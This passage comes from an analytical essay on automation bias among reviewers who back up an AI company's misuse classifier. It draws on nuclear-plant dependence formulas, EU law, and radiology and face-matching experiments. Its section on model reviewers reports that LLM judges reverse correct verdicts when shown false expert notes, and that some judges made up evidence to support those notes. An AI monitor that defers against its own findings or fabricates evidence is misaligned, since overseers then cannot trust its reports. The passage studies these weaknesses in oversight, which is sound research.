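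An outside tip works as a separate alarm and could deserve some credit. But a factor of ten would be much too high for the tips in the earlier example, which failed to reveal 64% of the cases the classifier missed.

### Putting a number on dependence

When two failures are neither independent nor certain to occur together, engineers need to estimate how much one raises the chance of the other. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024) explains that the early reactor safety study WASH-1400 avoided treating operators' errors as independent because doing so can make the estimated probability of human error unrealistically small.

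The most widely used formulas come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. Let N be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier affects her. THERP gives the probability that she fails after the preceding task has failed, at five levels of dependence:

| Dependence | Formula | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.15 |
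|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.060 | 0.193 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.271 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five equations are versions of one expression, a + (1 − a)N. The degree of dependence, a, can be read as the share of occasions on which the earlier failure guarantees the later one. On the remaining occasions, the person fails at her normal rate, N. The value of a is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

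When a person's own error rate, N, is small, dependence matters far more than skill. Under high dependence, training that cuts N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers her failure rate only from 0.505 to 0.5005. Even if N were zero, she would fail half the time.

THERP concerns successive human tasks, so applying it to a classifier and a reviewer is only an analogy. Dependence is complete for every case the classifier misses if the reviewer sees only flagged cases. It is probably between zero and complete when a reviewer gets a tip and then sees that the classifier found nothing wrong. In the previous section's example, seeing the classifier's result raised the reviewer's dismissal rate for disguised cases from 25% to 50%. The expression gives a = (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third, which lies between moderate and high dependence.

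The standard values of *a* deserve little confidence. Yang and Park point out that these values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts still use the same values more than four decades later.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the dependence, a, from experiments in which students operated a simplified reactor simulator. In one pair of tasks, five of fifteen students failed the first task, and one of those five also failed the second. If the normal error rate is assumed to be 0.001, the dependence is about 20%. Across eight pairs of tasks, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%.

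These results are preliminary, and each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures. The eight pairs exclude any with no joint failures, which would have given an estimate of zero. Still, the range is wide enough to cast doubt on assigning a reviewer "low dependence" without measuring the dependence.

The same data weakly suggest that screen design affects dependence. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two tasks used different areas of the simulator's interface, after accounting for five other factors. But it was about 28 points higher when the tasks required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are often parts of one continuous job. A reviewer may therefore not be independent of the classifier just because she does a different kind of work.

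The NRC has since developed a model that examines how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. An analyst applying it to a reviewer would ask how a missing flag affects whether the case reaches her, how long it waits, and what she sees when she opens it. The answers would be more useful to a company than choosing among five levels, because they show what it could fix.

### The reviewer against the conditions

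The following table applies the engineering conditions to dangerous cases that the classifier misses. It compares a reviewer who sees only flags with one who also receives tips from outside the company.

| Condition | Sees only flags | Also receives outside tips |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves her information intact | No, because the case never appears | Yes for reported cases, if she can open the full conversation |
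| Her controls work despite the failure | She may be able to ban the user, but has no reason to | Yes, if she can act without a flag |
| She has enough information | No | Depends on the tip and the account's history |
| She has enough time | No, because she never starts | Depends on when the tip arrives and how long it waits |
| She can correct her own mistakes | Not applicable, because she makes no decision | Only if someone rechecks dismissed tips in time |
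| Tests include the failure | Only if testers add unflagged cases, which she will not see | Yes, if testers submit realistic tips about unflagged cases |
| The company monitors her performance | Her record on flagged cases does not cover misses | Possible, if it tracks tips separately |
| Her alarm is independent of the classifier | No, the flag is the alarm | Yes, unless the classifier filters or ranks the tips |
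| Dependence is low | No, it is complete | Unknown until measured, and likely to rise if she sees the verdict |

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases is a much better backup against false alarms than against missed misuse, because false alarms reach her queue. The NRC also allows manual action as a remedy for a common-cause failure that makes a safety system act when it should not.

### What European law asks for

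Legal rules on human oversight mostly address false alarms and other wrongs that an automated decision can do to someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their possible automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

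Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and an AI company's misuse classifier probably isn't one. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product-safety laws, or if it has a listed use in a sensitive area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. Enforcing a chatbot's usage rules does not clearly fit either category. A similar tool could qualify if the police used it to assess suspects. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, but it does not require an independent human reviewer.

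Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require the overseer to have a source of cases separate from the system. The Act comes closest to requiring independence for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This makes a false match less likely to cause harm, but it does not help find a person the system failed to recognise.

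Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The article does not forbid showing staff the classifier's verdict before they decide.

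It is doubtful that Article 20 covers chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and disseminates it to the public. A private conversation does not fit that definition well, although a public gallery of generated images might. Where the article does apply, it can occasionally help catch content that a classifier missed. Someone who reports illegal content can complain if the platform refuses to act, which gives the case a second chance of reaching a person. This works only when someone outside the company already knows about the content.

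### The dispute over awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. A company might add a warning to the instructions and think it has done enough, even though tiredness, workload and screen design also affect how much people rely on a machine. They quote a European Parliament opinion that said, more broadly, that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. The Parliament also called for safety by design and proper training.

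One defence of the Act is that Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier read it this way, and conclude that companies should have to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They also suggest that the wording may be cautious because researchers are still working out what causes this bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to prevent it. Technical standards could fill the gap by referring to the latest research.

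Another criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls staffing and workload. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think reading the two articles together could extend the duty to deployers. The problem would be smaller for an AI company that builds its own classifier and employs its own reviewers, since it controls both the software and the working conditions.

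Enforcement would remain difficult. A regulator could rarely prove automation bias from a single bad decision, because the reviewer might have had good reasons to accept the machine's output. Re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the times of a reviewer's decisions. A long series of approvals only a few seconds apart would suggest that the reviewer was not reading the cases. But the experts may disagree about the right decision, particularly when it depends on fairness.

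Nuclear plants test crews in a simulator before relying on them. If crews miss a reading too often in the simulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not need to know why. A law could similarly require companies to measure how well reviewers perform when the classifier is wrong, though someone would still have to decide which answers were correct.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can make people distrust a machine too much. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to protect human autonomy. But a reviewer who sees only flagged cases will dismiss more of them if she distrusts the classifier. If the classifier missed 10% of dangerous cases, and warnings about automation bias raised her dismissal rate for the rest from 15% to 25%, the company would fail to act on 32.5% of all dangerous cases instead of 23.5%.

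## Experiments in which people see the machine's verdict

The earlier examples used invented rates for how often a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real case, including a rise from 25% to 50% when she learns that the classifier did not flag it. Researchers have measured such changes by giving people cases they can judge for themselves and varying the machine verdict they see.

A misuse reviewer can wrongly agree with the classifier whenever it sends her a harmless case. She can also miss something the classifier did not mark, either when an outside tip brings her an unflagged case or when the classifier highlights one passage of a long conversation and the dangerous part is elsewhere.

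### Cancers the computer did not mark

The mammography model described earlier depends on how often readers miss the cancers that the computer also misses. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment to measure this. Twenty practising readers saw the mammograms of 60 patients, half of whom had cancer, along with a printed copy showing the computer's marks. The researchers chose the set so that the computer failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. It put no marks on nine of those mammograms and marked only the wrong areas on the other 11.

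A decision was correct if the reader recalled a patient with cancer for more tests or did not recall a healthy one. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the marks.

| | Correct with marks | Correct without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, not marked | 21% | 46% |
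| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, not marked | 94% | 88% |

When readers couldn't see the computer's marks, they found 46% of the cancers it had left unmarked and 90% of those it had marked correctly. This gap of 44 percentage points arises because cancers that are hard for the computer to find also tend to be hard for people. When readers could see the marks, the gap grew to 60 points. The extra 16 points are a rough estimate of the computer's influence on readers.

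Six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was. Based on their answers, the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable. Excluding those cancers, readers in the experiment found 33% of the unmarked cancers when they saw the computer's output and 54% when they didn't.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group that saw the marks also recalled fewer patients in every row of the table, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That would explain part of the difference, but not why it was largest for unmarked cancers.

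The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about 30% of the cancers, and nobody told them it would now miss two thirds. Only ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting. Misuse reviewers might similarly welcome getting fewer flags, even if the number fell because the classifier had begun to miss a new kind of misuse.

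*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with current software. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the mammograms from 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers recalled a median of 71% for further tests without AI and 39% with it. All the readers worked without AI first, so practice might have affected the second round, but it would be more likely to improve their results than to worsen them.

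An eye tracker showed that readers fixed their gaze less often on the cancers that the AI had missed, at 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have seen the abnormality but dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected the same in their study.

These results make the invented jump from 25% to 50% look realistic. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. With those figures, the dependence formula from nuclear engineering gives (0.61 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or 0.45. The same formula gives 0.54 for the unmarked cancers in the older study, or 0.39 without the six that were probably undetectable. All three values are closer to high dependence (0.5) than to moderate dependence.

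The AI's false alarms did much less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described one healthy patient whose images carried three AI prompts with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on her images without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. The researchers advised AI vendors to focus on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

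### Stronger and weaker readers

An average can hide both help and harm. In the trial that preceded the 2004 study, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, once with the computer's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy patients they cleared.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the same data, taking account of each cancer's difficulty and each reader's skill, both measured from readings done without the computer. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's skill was the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy patients she recalled.

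For the 44 weaker readers, the software's marks raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The software had detected most of those cancers. For the six strongest readers, the marks lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (interval 3.4 to 25.7). The gain comes to about 32 extra correct decisions and the loss to about 13, because there were many more weaker readers and easier cancers.

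This analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues set the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after fitting their model to the data, and the evidence of harm comes from only six people. The best readers in one session may also have been partly lucky, in which case they would have done worse in the next anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because a reader's skill on their measure was not significantly related to the share of cancers she recalled.

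If the pattern is real, it is a problem for an AI company, which would normally send its hardest cases to its best reviewers. A misleading verdict would reduce those reviewers' accuracy the most, and a test that averaged over all reviewers and cases might show no effect.

### Following a wrong verdict

The software in those studies mainly pointed to places on an image. A misuse classifier may go further and give the reviewer a verdict. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with a supposed AI system suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

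| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, and helped most when the AI suggested too high a rating. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists were more than three times as biased towards the suggestion as very experienced ones, on the researchers' own measure.

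The figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there are no unaided readings of the same images to show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

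*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for bulging blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without AI, but only seven were with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect experts, but it fits the other results in suggesting that experts are misled less by an AI's false alarms than by its failures to flag a problem.

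Earlier verdicts also influence judgements outside medicine. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces looked. Some had no prior information, while others first saw a label with an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person, attributed to either a computer or a human. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings, and it made no difference which source was given. A company could therefore expect a colleague's note to prime a reviewer just as a classifier's label does.

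The same team (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) later repeated the experiment with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. The bias was stronger when masks made the faces harder to compare, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 paper that reviews this work. People also rely more on a machine when they are short of time, judging by the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). Misuse reviewers may well face both hard cases and time pressure.

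Following an alarm has different consequences in a misuse queue than in a clinic. If a reviewer sees only flagged cases, any tendency to agree with the flag makes her dismiss fewer real cases. In the earlier example, if seeing the flag cut her dismissals of real cases from 15% to 10%, the total miss rate would fall from 23.5% to 19%. But the company hired her to correct false alarms, and if seeing the flag also made her confirm 15% of the harmless cases instead of 5%, the number of people wrongly punished would triple, from about 50 to about 150.

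A verdict can also make the reviewer more likely to dismiss a flagged case, for example if the case arrives with a low score or a summary that calls it fiction. The results for unmarked cancers are the better guide in that situation.

### Labelling and checking text

None of these experiments tested professional misuse reviewers at an AI company. In the closest ones, paid online workers labeled or checked written material with suggestions from an AI. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of content moderation, mentions earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions, but its own subject is bias in disputes between people of unequal power.

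For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers read each of 200 excerpts about health and COVID-19 vaccination and chose labels from a list of 20 themes. Some also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on how the screen presented them. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

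The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The majority found that four excerpts mentioned basing a decision on data when workers saw no suggestions, and 19 when they did. With the suggestions, workers felt more confident but did not save any time.

The experiment measures influence rather than error because the themes are open to interpretation, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have pointed out themes that the workers had overlooked. Still, this influence can mislead anyone who uses human decisions to grade a machine. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A classifier's score would rise in a similar way if a company graded it against reviewers who had already read its verdicts.

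In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Workers caught 82% of slips such as a changed digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. By analogy, a misuse reviewer might notice that a summary names the wrong city but accept a verdict that misapplies the company's policy.

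Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through, but they also made fewer needless corrections and their overall accuracy was no lower. Small differences in effort may also matter in misuse review, but there the extra work often comes from agreeing with the machine. If a reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but has to write a report to pass it on, that difference could lead her to dismiss more real cases.

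Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell how many errors the AI's figures had caused. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, because they overlooked fewer of its errors, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, which is some evidence against the idea that a few early mistakes teach people to be careful.

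### Distrust and benefit

Professionals sometimes show the same useful scepticism. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a study in which an AI or a person gave the first opinion on a mammogram and a second reader made a further judgement. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. The second readers were more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague, whereas the volunteers in the face-matching experiment treated the two alike.

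This scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.

Correct advice helps people. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists judged 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling the two groups apart with AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that the radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has flagged the right area, but it can also lead a reader to miss a cancer elsewhere.

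In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, points to a similar contrast. He notes that a week after *Radiology* published the study by Taib and colleagues in July 2026, it published another in which AI helped general radiologists detect cancers at a rate closer to that of specialists.

If a machine is usually right, people will do better on average with its advice, and an experiment with many machine errors will overstate the harm that advice does in everyday work. But a reviewer meant to act as a backup matters most when the machine is wrong. The relevant figure for those cases is the drop from 71% to 39%, even if the advice improves average performance.

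### Deciding first and other remedies

An obvious remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments, including one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), found that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on AI. Pesapane recommends the practice to trainees as the protection that takes the least effort, but he did not test it.

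In the 2004 study, the researchers told the readers to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the computer's marks. The results were still poor, perhaps because nobody had to write down a decision first, or because some readers ignored the instruction.

Reviewers may change even a definite first decision after seeing an AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes an experiment in Milan in which radiologists made a decision, received deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes explained that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted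 the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

A reviewer's first decision, made before she sees the classifier's verdict, protects a case only if the company acts on it. Suppose she opens a conversation that came from an outside tip, judges it dangerous, and then learns that the classifier did not flag it. If she can simply revise her answer, she may still change it to match the classifier's verdict. The company could instead save her first answer and send the case to a specialist whenever that answer was "dangerous", whatever she decides later. It would then also have a record of how often the verdict changes her mind and whether the change was right. Specialists would get more false alarms, because she could no longer withdraw a mistaken "dangerous" answer after seeing the classifier's verdict.

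Explanations are a less promising remedy. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds on people checking whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An automated fact-checker did this better than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right about 60% of the time, while people working alone were right 69% of the time. The researchers gave those sentences to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

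People who saw an automated fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and evidence were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Neither a confidence score nor a warning that the output could mislead prevented the drop in accuracy from wrong verdicts.

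The best results came from showing people the search results and the quotations that the automated fact-checker had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences where the hidden verdict was correct, and did not fall where it was wrong. A company could do the same by giving a reviewer the earlier conversations and policy clauses that seem relevant, but not the label. The selection could still mislead the reviewer, who would not see what the software had left out.

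In a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, seeing the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy. A company that tests a screen design on new reviewers would therefore need to test it again once those reviewers have experience.

Telling people to ignore the machine does not seem to stop them from relying on it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. The algorithm gave the right answer on 60% of trials, a wrong one on 20% and none on the rest. How the machine is introduced may matter more. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites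 several experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which people's over-reliance on computer prompts varied with what the researchers had told them about the prompts and how the prompts appeared.

There is little evidence on the effect of accountability. Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions would be less prone to automation bias, according to Medical Xpress (2023), but his experiment did not test this. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of 0.75 pounds for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and found no clear improvement. Such a small bonus is a poor substitute for professional responsibility, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if reviewers had to justify their decisions to a supervisor.

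### When the reviewer is a model

An automated review may come before any human review, as in OpenAI's biology safeguards. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether AI reviewers are harder to sway than people.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judges had tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged the same work three times in the ordinary way and three times with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took the majority verdict from each set of three and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

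The note led each of the four judges to reverse some correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and up to 40% of them in the worst combination of judge and task set. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there but failed the agent because the expert had.

When the two most capable judges, both Claude models, wrongly changed a verdict, they had usually investigated properly and stated the right conclusion in their own words before deferring to the note. This happened in 67% of one model's wrongly changed verdicts and 75% of the other's. They also changed their verdicts more often in cases where they investigated for longer. The other two judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence to support the note.

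A confident statement that a fault existed influenced the judge far more than a request to check for one. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one correct verdict in ten. A classifier's label is usually closer to the confident statement, so a company might do better to phrase the label as a question for the reviewing model.

Brown and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. With one of the Claude models, the note made 18% of correct verdicts wrong, and a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut this to 5%. The instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. This loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge simply agreed with a note that happened to be right.

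Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested which kind of false claim does more damage. They asked language models to find security flaws in short pieces of code, and supplied notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was absent. With one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, false assurances reduced the share of real flaws it found from 75% to 64%, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings raised its accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check and found it.

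The researchers fixed their prediction before testing seven more models. As predicted, false assurances shifted verdicts more than false warnings did. Similarly, mammogram readers often rejected the AI's false alarms but missed the cancers it did not flag.

Brown and colleagues found the opposite on four of their five sets of tasks, where a false claim of failure turned more correct verdicts wrong than a false claim of success did. The results may differ because Liu and Gao's claims were easier to check. Their notes pointed to particular lines of code, so a model that doubted a warning could look at the line. A judge told only that an expert found some requirements unmet has nothing specific to refute. If so, a reviewing model would be less easily misled by a false flag that cites the suspicious sentence than by one that gives only a score, and most easily misled by a false note that a conversation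 is safe.

Liu and Gao had more success changing the procedure than changing the instructions. Their most promising instruction, which told the model to treat each assurance as a claim to verify, failed on new code. They then had deepseek-chat check every note against the code in a separate step before the audit, and showed it which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points without making true notes less useful. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

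A company can test a model for priming much more easily than it can test a person, because the model will not remember seeing the case before. The company can submit the same conversation twice, once with the classifier's verdict and once without. If the two answers differ, the verdict influenced the review, and the company can send the case to a human who has seen neither answer.

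## Experiments in which a machine chooses what people see

Even if a company hides the classifier's verdict from its reviewers, the classifier still determines which cases are in the queue, how many of them are real misuse, and their order. Experiments with simulated luggage, mammograms and fingerprints suggest that the mix and order of cases affect how people judge each one.

### Rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search artificial luggage for targets. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on cancer screening. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

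Some of these misses may come from haste. A person who has answered "nothing here" fifty times in a row may press the same key before she has finished looking. People who can take back their last answer sometimes catch such mistakes, so an undo button might help reviewers who dismiss cases with one click. It would not help if the rarity of misuse had changed how much evidence they want before they call something misuse.

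The rarest targets are the hardest to catch. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A review queue could have the same problem even if 8% of it is real misuse, because most of that 8% might be spam and only one case in several thousand might be a planned poisoning.

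Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms from 50 patients with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep the share of mammograms showing cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

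The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways besides the number of cancers. The radiologists there knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful, which is the opposite of what happened. But only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the clinic results depend partly on who happened to get which case.

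Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people might miss more targets: they have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they have begun to demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to tell targets apart did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

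The true shift is probably smaller than that. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals reject small studies with unimpressive results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Still, if rarity mainly changes the standard reviewers apply, teaching them to recognise misuse better would not undo the change.

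Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. It also raised false alarms. Searching in pairs did not help, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to fix the problem by adding a second reviewer to the same queue.

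### Categories that widen

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students hundreds of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots scarce, the students began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, or told them to be consistent and offered a bonus for it.

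One of the seven studies closely resembled misuse review. Its 84 participants played members of an ethics board, approving or rejecting 240 short research proposals. For half of the participants, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that would cause itching but was described as a remedy for it. The other participants, for whom the share stayed at a third, did not change.

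Feedback appears to explain the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they were told after each dot whether they had been right, and looser when they got no feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever they can see. A person without feedback notices only that she has been saying "blue" less often, and may make up for it by saying it more. With feedback, she notices that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, because few blue dots are left to miss, so she says "blue" less to avoid false alarms. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of dots, people who had first worked with feedback kept their strict standard after the feedback stopped, and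 the category did not widen.

More evidence supports the strict shift than the loose one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for cancerous blood cells or road hazards. Without feedback, participants did not become stricter when targets grew rare, but they did not reliably become looser either. Misuse review combines both kinds of task, since a reviewer must find the telling passage in a long conversation and then decide whether it falls into a forbidden category.

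### How the threshold moves the standard

A classifier's threshold sets how common real misuse is in the queue. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold raised the number of flags from 1,000 to 5,000 and cut the share of real misuse from 8% to 1.8%.

We can estimate the size of the effect using the reviewer from earlier examples, who confirms 85% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose her impressions of how dangerous cases are follow one bell curve for real cases and another for harmless ones, and she confirms a case when her impression exceeds her standard. If she raises that standard by half a standard deviation, she confirms 70% of real cases and 1.6% of harmless ones. If she lowers it by the same amount, those rates become 94% and 12.6%. Half a standard deviation is an invented figure, but the error rates of Evans and colleagues' radiologists imply a shift of about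 0.44 standard deviations.

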